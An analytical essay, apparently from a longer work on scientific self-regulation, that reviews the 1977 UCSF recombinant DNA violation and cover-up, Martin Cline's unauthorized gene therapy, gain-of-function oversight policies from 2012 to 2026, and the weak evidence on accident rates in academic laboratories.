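Ullrich wanted to use a new plasmid called pBR322. In mid-January 1977 the advisory committee approved it provisionally but asked for more data before NIH's director certified it. A colleague told Ullrich by telephone that pBR322 was "approved". Ullrich says he did not know certification was a separate step, his English was limited, and official notices never reached junior researchers. William Rutter, the department head, agreed that Ullrich could go ahead and did not check. Another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, also used pBR322 before it was certified, to clone a different gene.

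On 4 February Ullrich and others learned at a meeting that pBR322 was not certified. They made no new clones, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. On 1 March an NIH official, William Gartland, told the head of Ullrich's laboratory, Howard Goodman, that nobody was allowed to use the plasmid yet. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first gene anyone had cloned from a mammal.

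In mid-March Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science. Rutter later testified that he had meant the call "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". They agreed that the laboratory would destroy the clones, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. The group repeated the cloning with it and announced its success at a press conference on 23 May, without mentioning the earlier attempt. NIH certified pBR322 itself on 7 July.

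Rutter and Goodman did not tell the university's biosafety committee. Its chairman heard rumours in May through a technician, but the committee did not learn enough at its 3 June meeting to realize that anyone had broken the rules. Gartland, who ran NIH's recombinant DNA office, apparently found out on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called him. Wade's article appeared on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly, while a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. The Senate held hearings in November. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action.

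In 1995 the trial judge in a patent case between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly found that the researchers had knowingly gone on using the plasmid, had kept purified DNA from it after destroying the bacteria, and had published data from it as though they came from pMB9. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had also destroyed the DNA, but the judge did not believe them. Goodman had contacted Lilly on 9 March and met Genentech's representatives on 12 March. His note of a call to Genentech on 15 March includes the words "Lay low. Not approved." The judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results, and that Rutter had not been candid when he told the Senate otherwise. In 1997 an appeals court, the Federal Circuit, reversed the ruling that this conduct made the patent unenforceable. It held that the choice of plasmid would not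 have mattered to a patent examiner, but it did not overturn the finding about which plasmid the group had used.

The forbidden experiment put nobody in danger. According to Cook-Deegan, pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmid the group used legally afterwards. Ullrich's original mistake was understandable, and in June Stetten apologized to the university for NIH's poor communication. The serious failure was that senior scientists at the university and at NIH were not candid. That spring Congress was considering bills to regulate the field, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach could have brought a stricter law. Scientists who wanted to keep regulating themselves therefore had a strong reason to say nothing.

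### Harvard and Martin Cline

Soon after Wade's article, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, used a freedom-of-information request to look into Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School. Thomas had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines, but he thought the dangers were "imaginary". The group found that NIH had no signed agreement covering his experiments. NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it and Harvard investigated, so he lost more research time than anyone at UCSF did for an actual violation. The investigators found confused paperwork but no breach of the laboratory rules, although Thomas had misled Harvard's biosafety committee to hurry it along.

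Martin Cline, who chaired the haematology department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. He wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' cells. UCLA's committee on human experiments questioned the plan for 14 months. Cline resisted an outside review because he did not want competitors to learn his ideas. When four outside experts eventually looked at the plan, all of them called it premature. In July 1980 he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy, using recombinant DNA after telling both patients and his collaborators that he would not. UCLA's committee rejected his proposal the day after the second treatment.

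An NIH scientist heard rumours that were spreading among blood researchers. Cline denied having done the experiments when an NIH ethicist telephoned him. NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department, NIH ended several of his grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications. Both patients had other treatment and lived for more than a decade. Cook-Deegan considers the breach of patients' rights much more serious than the breach of the DNA guidelines.

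A journalist or a campaign group, rather than a local committee, exposed each of these cases. In two of them, colleagues noticed something and their gossip eventually reached a reporter. Gossip is a weak safeguard for work that few people know about, and nobody can say how many other breaches were never talked about.

### Why most people complied

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, consider the guidelines a four-decade success for self-regulation. They credit researchers' willingness to pause exciting work, their concern for public health, and their unusual openness with other disciplines, the press and the public. The pause of 1974 fits this account well. Scientists observed it before NIH had any guidelines to enforce and before the fight in Congress, so they must have complied mainly out of conscience and concern for their reputations. The claim of unusual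 openness is harder to accept, given the guest list and the undisclosed patent.

After 1976, researchers who ignored the guidelines also risked losing NIH's money. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, stresses this in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, and notes that the committee met in public. He also sees a good theoretical case for separating oversight of research from its funding. NIH did both, so its oversight was not independent, and Stetten's telephone call with Rutter shows how friendly it could be. An AI company funded by investors and customers has no equivalent funder that could cut it off for breaking a safety rule.

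Legislation was also a threat. Congress had two bills before it in March 1977, and members introduced fourteen more over the next few years. None became law, partly because scientists lobbied hard against them, but researchers understood that a scandal could change that. Cook-Deegan says that companies and other privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily. They may have done so out of conscience, or because they preferred NIH's rules to whatever Congress would write.

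Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, banned recombinant DNA research without waiting for Congress to act. The ban followed a bitter public debate and was to last until the city's citizens and council were satisfied that the research was safe. A committee of citizens examined the question, and the city lifted the ban in early 1977. Several other local governments passed their own measures. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then went to a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, where he complained that nobody had invited him and asked who was going to control the research.

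His complaint resembles that of the historians and sociologists whom Yi summarizes. They argue that by treating the problem as purely technical, the organizers of Asilomar kept the decision among people like themselves. Fredrickson's account of scientists uniting against the lawyers supports this. But a scientist can want to stay in control and also sincerely fear causing an epidemic, and Berg had stopped his own experiment more than three years before he had lawyers to worry about. The critics have a stronger case about the result, since the scientists set the first rules with little outside input. NIH added more members from outside science to its committee in late 1978.

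Yi finds that in the late 1970s scientists' arguments about patents, secrecy and the burden of regulation increasingly overshadowed their earlier worries about safety. Scientists had already competed without companies being involved, as when Watson tried to bully Lewis into handing over his viruses in 1971. Commerce gave them more reasons to conceal how and when they obtained a result, because a patent could depend on the date. It also affected oversight, because companies began sending proposals to the advisory committee around 1980 and its members had to decide whether to review trade secrets in closed meetings.

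### What the relaxation of the rules shows

NIH first loosened the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and went much further in the early 1980s. By then, specialists at a 1977 meeting had dismissed the fear that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* might become a dangerous germ, and years of experiments had produced none of the feared harms. Walters estimates the whole process delayed the field by two or three years at most.

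Nobody in 1975 had a sound basis for estimating the danger, so a short delay to find out was reasonable, even though some people conclude that the alarm was a mistake. The scientists also deserve some credit for changing the rules when the evidence changed. In 1980 and 1981, some of the organizers of Asilomar were among those who proposed going further, by abolishing the advisory committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee and relaxed the rules instead. The organizers may simply have followed the evidence, but the rules also inconvenienced them.

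The lack of accidents is very weak evidence that the scientists worked safely. If the bacteria were harmless, careless laboratories would have had the same clean record as careful ones. The UCSF group hurt nobody when it broke a safety rule, and it would have hurt nobody if it had broken several more. Evidence on whether scientists can run dangerous work safely under their own rules has to come from work with organisms that make people ill.

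## Gain-of-function research and the limits of self-regulation

Gain-of-function research includes any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is uncontroversial, but the disputed experiments could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. They were a harder test of scientists' restraint than mirror bacteria, because the researchers already had grants, staff and results when other people asked them to stop.

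### The H5N1 experiments

In the early 2000s a growing number of people caught a bird flu virus called H5N1 from close contact with birds. By one estimate it killed about 60% of the people infected, but there were no confirmed cases of one person giving it to another. Virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread through the air among mammals, which might start a pandemic. By 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had found that it could, at least among ferrets, whose airways resemble those of people.

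NIH funded both projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The US government did not issue its first policy on screening such research for misuse until 2012, so the decision to go ahead had rested mainly with the researchers, their institutions and their grant reviewers.

The public dispute was about whether to publish the results. The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee with up to 25 voting members. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists their fields, which range from microbiology to law enforcement. In December 2011 the board advised the authors and journals to leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it reversed its advice and supported publication. Both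 papers appeared that year.

The board was entitled to change its mind when it saw new material. But it could only advise, and it reviewed the work too late to affect anything except the papers. The modified viruses already existed and posed a risk of an accident. Nobody outside the usual grant process had asked beforehand whether the findings would be worth that risk.

Influenza researchers from several countries declared a moratorium on gain-of-function research in January 2012. They did not resume until 2013, according to The Verge Today's *White house halts research into super strains of infectious diseases* (2014). The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* also describes a pause of a year. These scientists gave up a year of work already under way, which is more than most signatories of the mirror-life warning had to give up. While the leading laboratories kept to the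 pause, it also protected the public from the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone.

However, the pause began only after both groups had their results, so neither lost credit for them. The researchers also ended it themselves, and those who announced in 2013 that work could resume included some of the people with the most to gain from it. The biologists of the 1970s had done much the same, but they met people from outside their field first, and NIH adopted their conclusions as interim rules within a day.

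### Who could stop the work

From 2014, the US government took over some of the researchers' authority. The table shows, for each arrangement, who identified risky projects, who decided what to do about them, and what could happen to a scientist who did not comply.

| Arrangement | Who identifies risky work | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 pause | The researchers | The researchers | None |
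| 2014 funding pause | NIH | The White House, with later exemptions for some projects | Loss of federal money for the work |
| 2017 framework | The funding agency | The funding agency, after non-binding advice from a department group | Whatever the grant's terms allow |
| 2024 policy | The researcher and institution, then the funding agency | The funding agency, after a department review for the riskiest work | Whatever the grant's terms allow |
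| 2025 executive order | NIH staff | NIH's leadership, on White House orders | Suspension or termination of funding |
| 2026 policy | The researcher and institution, then the funding agency | The funding agency, after non-binding advice from a government body | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and other legal penalties |

Every government arrangement in the table works through federal funding. The Federal Select Agent Program enforces a separate law that regulates who may possess certain dangerous organisms and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. But the law covers only those on a list, and a gain-of-function experiment might start with an organism that is not on it.

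### The 2014 pause and the two camps

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Its reasons included the H5N1 dispute and a series of unrelated accidents at government laboratories. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming projects it thought the pause covered. Seven of the 18 projects later received exemptions, according to a Congressional Research Service paper (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts 21 affected projects.

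Kawaoka told a reporter that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments already under way (NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014)). He called the research important to protecting public health and hoped the issues around it would eventually be resolved. His cooperation is little evidence of his own restraint, since he would have lost the funding anyway.

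Scientists had already divided over this research that summer. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, helped found the Cambridge Working Group, which wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that researchers could do such work safely and that public health depended on it. Its members included virologists who worked with dangerous viruses.

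As with fission and mirror life, some of the strongest warnings about gain-of-function research came from scientists who did not do it. They lose nothing when that research stops, and they may know less about how a laboratory contains a virus.

Experts still disagreed more than a decade later. Auditors interviewed eight specialists in biosafety, biosecurity and biomedicine for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said the disputed research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of them called the advances incremental. Four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed. Seven thought it posed real risks, while the eighth thought people exaggerated the risks because they distrusted scientists. Eight people are too few to represent the field, but their even split on the main practical benefit is a reason not to let either side decide alone.

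The biosecurity board studied the question during the pause and found in 2016 that a small subset of the research carried risks serious enough to need further oversight. It recommended a special review before anyone funded a project that might produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It also wanted the government to find ways to oversee such work no matter who paid for it. The government has still not fully done this.

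### Four referrals under the 2017 framework

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, set up the special review, and the pause ended. GAO's earlier report *High-Risk Research* (January 2023) describes the procedure. The funding agency first looked for proposals that it could "reasonably" expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. It sent these to a group of specialists from across the department, who considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The group made a recommendation, but the funding agency made the final decision.

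The group could therefore review only what the funder chose to send. NIH had referred three proposals by the 2023 report and four by July 2025. Researchers or officials changed three of the four to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the other. Over much of the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the organisms and toxins covered by the government's separate dual-use policies. Most of those probably had nothing to do with enhancing a pandemic pathogen, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

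The low number has at least three possible explanations, some of which reflect worse on NIH than others. First, the framework's definition was narrow, excluding pathogens found in nature, surveillance of them, and work connected with developing and producing vaccines. Second, researchers could avoid a referral by removing the risky part of a proposal, an option that NIH's infectious disease institute offered them. In that case the framework did some good that the count missed, but the department published no figures on how many proposals changed in this way. Third, NIH's reviewers may have been too lenient.

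There is some evidence that NIH reviewed such work leniently. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a 2016 decision, made during the funding pause, about proposed coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to this campaign group, the NIH scientists on the review committee discussed their worries privately but relied on assumptions instead of checking further. NIH reportedly concluded that the project fell outside both the pause and the later framework. Critics think it should have been covered, but defenders answer that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the research did not make it more transmissible. The dispute was over what the definition covered, and NIH decided that question while funding the work.

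The origin of COVID-19 is disputed, so the pandemic cannot serve as evidence about how well scientists regulate themselves. In December 2024, the majority on a House subcommittee judged a laboratory or research-related accident likely, while the minority said a natural origin was also plausible.

In February 2022 the government asked the biosecurity board to review the framework (NSABB, 2023). The board concluded that NIH referred few projects for closer scrutiny, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. It wanted oversight to reach beyond "a small fraction of the life sciences research enterprise" and to be more transparent. The department group deliberated in secret, and few outsiders knew who was in it. The board includes many scientists, so its criticism of other scientists' leniency counts somewhat in the profession's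 favour.

GAO expects an overseer to be structurally separate from the organizations it oversees and to have enough authority to make them comply. Its more basic complaint was that the framework met neither condition, because the reviewers worked in the same department as the funder and the funder could ignore them. GAO also asked the department to define "reasonably anticipated" so that officials would refer similar projects consistently. The department had not done so by December 2025, nearly three years later.

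### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It divided the research into two categories. Research institutions and funding agencies would oversee the first, which covered dual-use work with a longer list of organisms and toxins. The second covered experiments that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, and these would also need a review by the funding agency's parent department.

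Some scientists thought the existing rules were already strict. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH science policy official, told a Senate committee that July that the US system was imperfect but arguably the world's most rigorous for pathogen research (Wolinetz (2024)). Earlier that year, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, and a group of virologists supported periodic review of the rules but urged the government to change them carefully, so as not to obstruct research needed against pandemics. These views are compatible with the board's criticism, because even the strictest system in the world can miss most of the cases that matter.

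The 2024 policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). They took more than fourteen months, during which it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

Within two days of the order, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped taking new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH's *Implementation Update*). On 18 June it announced that it would end support for such work by foreign organizations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest.

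### The projects suspended in 2025

NIH then had to decide which of its existing projects the order covered. Its leaders asked staff at the infectious disease institute for every project that might meet the definition. The staff listed these projects, then removed the ones they judged not to be dangerous. According to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, this filtering was inappropriate. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

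NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. Many of these were basic studies of the bacterium. Memoli flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension.

In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, organized a letter protesting the loss of dozens of grants. The signatories said that the grants included work long recognized as essential to public health, and that the research was already under a high level of scrutiny (ASM). ASM represents the researchers who lost the grants, and the biosecurity board had doubted that the scrutiny was adequate for potential pandemic pathogens. But ASM's case is strong on tuberculosis, because the disease is already widespread and doctors need better drugs for it, whereas the argument that began in 2011 was about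 experiments that might start a new pandemic.

Memoli also had a reasonable argument. When the government asks for every project that *might* be dangerous, a funder's staff should not quietly shorten the list using their own judgement, because the government is partly trying to check that judgement. But somebody eventually has to remove the harmless projects from the list, or they stay frozen along with the dangerous ones. NIH had taken that job away from its staff scientists before anyone else was ready to do it.

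Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 5 are too dangerous to fund. A lenient reviewer might flag 2 of the 5 and 1 harmless proposal, bothering hardly anyone but letting 3 dangerous projects through. A strict reviewer might flag all 5, but also 5% of the other 995, or about 50. Of the 55 flagged projects, 91% would be harmless. Strict screening is bound to look absurd when dangerous projects are rare, even if the reviewer correctly clears 95% of the harmless ones.

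A second review can fix most of this. If it clears nine out of ten harmless projects, only about 5 of the 50 remain on hold. If it clears one in ten dangerous projects, an average of 0.5 get through, compared with 3 under the lenient reviewer. These numbers are invented, but they show why the government needed a second set of reviewers before it suspended projects broadly. In 2025 it had none, and the suspended researchers had to wait.

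### What the 2026 policy requires

The White House approved a replacement policy on 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it on 28 July. The policy (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere, and for life sciences research abroad that involves countries, institutions or individuals on a list of concern. Other foreign work that might pose a threat needs an assessment of whether the host institution can oversee it properly.

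Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and if it could seriously harm society, for example through an epidemic or a major loss to agriculture. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, widening the range of hosts it can infect, weakening the protection that people get from immunity or medicine, and reviving an extinct pathogen. Creating a mirror organism also counts, so the voluntary restraint that Adamala and her colleagues asked for is now a condition of federal funding in the United States.

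A middle category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes. The government may fund such work after a special review to make sure it does not belong in the banned category.

The principal investigator must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. An official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful. If the work might qualify, the investigator analyses its risks and benefits with a local committee of at least five people who know the science and have no conflict of interest. The funding agency checks the statements and sends potential cases to a single national review body, which should answer within 90 days where practicable. The agency then decides.

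Investigators must also monitor their work after they receive funding. If an experiment may have crossed into the banned category, they must stop at once and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Investigators who fail to recognize and report such a result can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Their institution can lose funding too. Agencies must state in every award that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain its money by deception.

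These penalties are much heavier than those in the 2017 framework, but they depend on somebody noticing a breach. The review body may audit up to 25% of investigators' statements that their work is outside the rules. If an audit exposes a false statement half the time, a dishonest investigator has at most a one-in-eight chance of being caught by a random audit in a given year. If the penalty is a five-year ban, the expected loss is at most about seven and a half months of funding.

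Random audits deter lying well when an honest answer would lead only to a 90-day review, because most investigators would rather accept the delay than risk the penalty for lying. They work poorly when the project belongs in the banned category and the investigator would lose a five-year grant by saying so. Audits therefore deter lying least where the work is most dangerous. The agency has to catch such cases when it reads the proposal, or a colleague has to report them.

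The policy also relies more on judgement than some earlier rules did. The dual-use policy of 2014 applied to 15 named organisms and toxins, so anyone could check whether a project was covered. The new policy replaces lists with a risk assessment. A project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Scientists estimate that likelihood, starting with the one applying for the grant. But a list would miss a dangerous experiment that began with an organism nobody had thought to include.

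Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording could confuse researchers about what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). ASM said the policy defines its categories so broadly that it will impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would make accidents less likely but would not stop anyone from misusing a published result.

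Heavy penalties combined with vague rules also give cautious investigators a reason to avoid any research the rules might restrict. Some will never propose useful projects that a reviewer would have approved, so no one will count those projects as losses.

### Whether the review body is independent

The health department promises that an "independent third-party review body" will evaluate potentially dangerous research impartially (ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). CIDRAP calls it a US government board. The policy also uses the department's name, but its terms support CIDRAP's description. The federal funding agencies set up the body, its members are "officials and subject matter experts", and it belongs to the United States Government. The funding agency may reject its recommendations.

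It is still an improvement on the health department's 2017 review group. It must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report every year on its recommendations. It also covers all the funding agencies, whereas only the health department set up a review under the 2017 guidance. The members do not conduct the research they review, but they answer to the agencies that pay for it, so their oversight is not fully independent.

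The Senate has considered a stronger form of oversight. The Risky Research Review Act would create a board whose decisions bind the funding agencies, and would require regular audits by the head of GAO (U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-264*). A Senate committee approved the bill in the last Congress, and members of both chambers introduced versions again in 2025.

A government body can also be too close to the White House, not just to scientists. The president's office has the final say over every agency's plan for carrying out the 2026 policy. An administration hostile to a field can use that control to stop harmless work, and the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest this concern is realistic. If the administration favors a field, agency heads can ask for a faster review on grounds of national security or a declared emergency. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make either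 pressure easier to spot, but the policy requires only an annual report that leaves out sensitive material.

The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The policy gives the guidance deadline as 120 days in one place and 180 in another, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier one. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to appoint their committees and officials. In September 2026, more than a year after the suspensions began, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the projects flagged in 2025 as paused. The pause is meant to continue until the guidance and the review body are both in place.

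The ban also does not cover research at institutions that take no federal money for the life sciences. The policy strongly encourages them to adopt similar procedures, and refusing may count against them if they ever apply for federal funds. A company that never intends to apply has little reason to worry about that. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector does about a quarter of the research on human pathogens in the United States.

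## University laboratories: accidents, compliance and reporting

Principal investigators direct the daily work in university laboratories, so these laboratories should have a good safety record if scientists' control over their own work makes it safe. Their record is hard to assess. In *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, Ménard and Trant (2020) knew of no researcher, university, regulator or professional body that had compiled yearly totals of accidents in academic laboratories.

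Infections caught at work are the accidents that matter most for dual-use biology. Blacksell and colleagues found 309 from 2000 to 2021, and Dhawan and colleagues found 712 from 2000 to 2024. The second count covers only three more years, so unless those years produced more infections than the previous 22, the two teams must have searched in different places or counted differently.

Neither total is a rate, which would require knowing how many people handled dangerous organisms and for how long. Both leave out infections that nobody noticed or reported. Paul Berg learned of his staff's exposure to SV40 only because he had their blood tested, and a laboratory that ran no such test would have had nothing to report. Counts like these can't show whether university laboratories cause more infections than others, or whether the scientists who run them are careful.

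Chemistry offers somewhat better evidence because explosions are easier to trace to a laboratory than infections are. Chemical accidents seldom threaten anyone outside the building, but professors have much the same control over the work as they do in biology, so these accidents are a reasonable test of how that control affects safety.

### The claim that academic laboratories are 11 times as dangerous

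In 2013 William Banholzer, a senior executive at Dow Chemical, and executives from two other chemical companies wrote to the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* about safety teaching. They called the facts "unequivocal" and said that, according to government statistics, researchers were 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. The claim was mistaken, but it spread widely. Undark's *Warning* (2016), an article about laboratory deaths, included the number until a reader pointed out the mistake and the editors removed it.

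The executives had divided the injury and illness rate for the whole college and university sector, including groundskeepers and dining-hall staff, by the rate for all of Dow, including its factories, so they had not compared laboratories. In August 2016 the magazine added a note to the letter calling the statistic inaccurate. *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* (Chemjobber, 2016) reproduces the note. Jyllian Kemsley, an editor at the magazine, had questioned the number soon after the letter appeared. Dow told her that its research laboratories had about the same injury rate per employee as the rest of the company, according to *Source of the OSHA statement* (Kemsley, 2016). If so, Dow's figure may have been a fair estimate for its laboratories, but the sector-wide figure was not an estimate for university laboratories.

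Dow was also an unusually safe company. Bruce Backus, who ran health and safety at Washington University in St. Louis, asked Banholzer where the number came from. *Source of the OSHA statement* (Backus, 2016) pointed out that the same reasoning would make DuPont's and Corning's laboratories three to five times as dangerous as an "industrial lab", although executives from companies with those names had signed the letter.

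Comparing whole sectors makes the gap disappear. In 2014, chemical manufacturers had 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, and private educational services had 2.1. Edward Chainani, a safety engineer at the University of Illinois, posted these official figures to an email list for chemical safety specialists, and *Source of the OSHA statement* (Wood-Black, 2016) quoted his message in full. The sector comparison is fairer to universities but no more informative about laboratories, because the educational figure includes primary schools.

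Before the 11-times figure appeared, James Kaufman, who founded a laboratory safety institute, had said for years that accident rates were 10 to 100 times higher in academic laboratories. He told Backus that he had based his estimates on surveys of a few chemistry departments in the 1980s. Kaufman, Banholzer and Backus all agreed that safety in academic laboratories had to improve, and perhaps people check a number less than they should when it supports a good cause.

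### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of accident rates at universities and companies would count only people who work in laboratories, adjust for their hours, use one definition of an injury, and match laboratories doing similar work. Matching the work is hardest, because a university group often tries a reaction nobody has run before, while a company may run a known one thousands of times. A higher accident rate at the university might therefore come from the work rather than carelessness.

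Most injuries at a university happen outside its laboratories. *Analysis of injury data to improve safety and training* (Simmons, Matos and Simpson, 2017) reports that laboratory accidents made up 18.4% of the incidents people reported at Iowa State University from 2001 to 2014. Backus found that his university's laboratories had a much lower injury rate than the university as a whole, and that slips, falls and traffic accidents caused most of the serious harm across the university.

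Banholzer pointed out in reply that most universities leave students out of their injury data. American occupational safety law protects paid workers, so a burn may not count if the person hurt is an undergraduate rather than a technician. Universities differ on whether to count graduate students on stipends, and some states exempt public universities from reporting altogether.

Backus and Banholzer could both be right about a university whose official injury statistics leave out students who are not on the payroll. Suppose it has 10,000 full-time employees and records 200 injuries a year, or 2 per 100. The 1,000 employees who work in laboratories have 10 of those injuries, or 1 per 100. The same laboratories also have 1,000 students who are not on the payroll, and they have 30 injuries a year. With these students included, the laboratory rate is 40 injuries among 2,000 people, or 2 per 100,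 which is twice the recorded rate.

Other counts have similar problems. Peter Ashbrook, the head of research safety at the University of Illinois, looked at a memorial list of people who had died in laboratories. In a message reposted in *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference* (Jeskie, 2015), he wrote that only 4 of the 18 American deaths in the previous ten years had happened at universities. He added that the list can't show whether universities are safer without the number of people working in each kind of laboratory. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, has gathered reports of 120 accidents in academic research laboratories since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths. Ménard and Trant note that these include only accidents severe enough that universities had to report them.

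So nobody knows whether a researcher is safer at a university or at a company. Banholzer's statistic doesn't support his conclusion, though the conclusion may well be true.

### What researchers say they do

In 2012 a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the publisher of *Nature* and a company that sells laboratory safety software surveyed about 2,400 scientists around the world about the precautions they take in the laboratory. *Laboratory safety attitudes and practices* (Schröder, Huang and colleagues, 2015) analysed the American responses. The table gives the share of respondents who said they used their organization's official form to assess the risks of an experiment, and the shares who said they wore protective equipment.

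| Workplace | Respondents | Official risk-assessment form | Lab coat | Eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 991 | 18% | 66% | 61% |
| Government | 133 | 36% or 51% | 73% | 76% |
| Industry | 120 | 43% | 87% | 83% |

The study's abstract puts the share of government researchers who used the form at 51%, while Ménard and Trant put it at 36%. Academic researchers came last on all three measures with either figure. If the respondents were a random sample, chance could easily explain the difference in form use between government and industry with either figure, but not the gap of at least 18 points between academia and the other two.

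The respondents were not a random sample, however. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports that the organizers emailed scientists registered on *Nature*'s website and asked research leaders to pass the survey on. A professor with no interest in safety was probably less likely to forward it, so the survey may have missed some of the worst laboratories. People also tend to overstate how often they do what they know they should, and nobody watched the respondents work to check their answers. These biases could make every group look safer than it was, but they would account for the gap between academia and industry only if industrial researchers exaggerated much more than academic ones.

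The difference between countries is more useful for deciding who should be in charge. Almost two-thirds of the British scientists in the survey said they used an approved form to assess risk, compared with about a quarter of the Americans. More than half of the Americans said they assessed risk "informally". British regulators require a written assessment, and British scientists are probably no more conscientious than American ones, so the simplest explanation is that they fill in the form because they have to. Filling in a form doesn't make an experiment safe, and one respondent complained that more paperwork, if it had any effect, made a laboratory less safe. But if scientists reliably assessed risks without outside pressure, the law should have made less difference.

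People who valued safety did not always follow safe practices either. In a small pilot study of 56 people in Canadian chemistry and biology laboratories, 88% said safety was a high priority where they worked, but only 40% said they wore protective equipment at all times, and 27% said they never assessed the risks before an experiment. Ménard and Trant, who describe the study, found no research on whether people with better attitudes to safety behave more safely. This lack of research matters because the case for scientists as leaders rests largely on their attitudes.

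### What the professor sees and what the professor changes

The survey gives some reason to doubt the fourth premise of the case for scientist-led organizations, that the leader's caution reaches daily practice. Among senior scientists, 36% said that safety took precedence over everything else in their laboratory, but only 12% of junior ones agreed. About 40% of junior scientists said that somebody worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26% of senior ones. More than a quarter of the junior researchers had suffered an injury they never reported to their supervisor.

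Junior researchers probably saw more of what happened in the lab, since more than half of them spent over 40 hours a week at the bench, compared with a fifth of their seniors. This difference also means that those who decide how carefully to work are often not the ones who could get hurt.

In the survey's best-known finding, 72% of junior academic researchers whose principal investigators did not actively support safety reported witnessing or suffering three or more major injuries. The figure was 36% among those whose principal investigators checked that people worked safely.

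The 72% and 36% figures look too high. Galitzer (2015) reports in *Lab safety* that only 30% of all academic respondents in the same survey had witnessed even one major injury, meaning one that needed medical attention. The two figures may refer to a smaller group of respondents, and they shouldn't be read as the share of young scientists who have seen three serious accidents.

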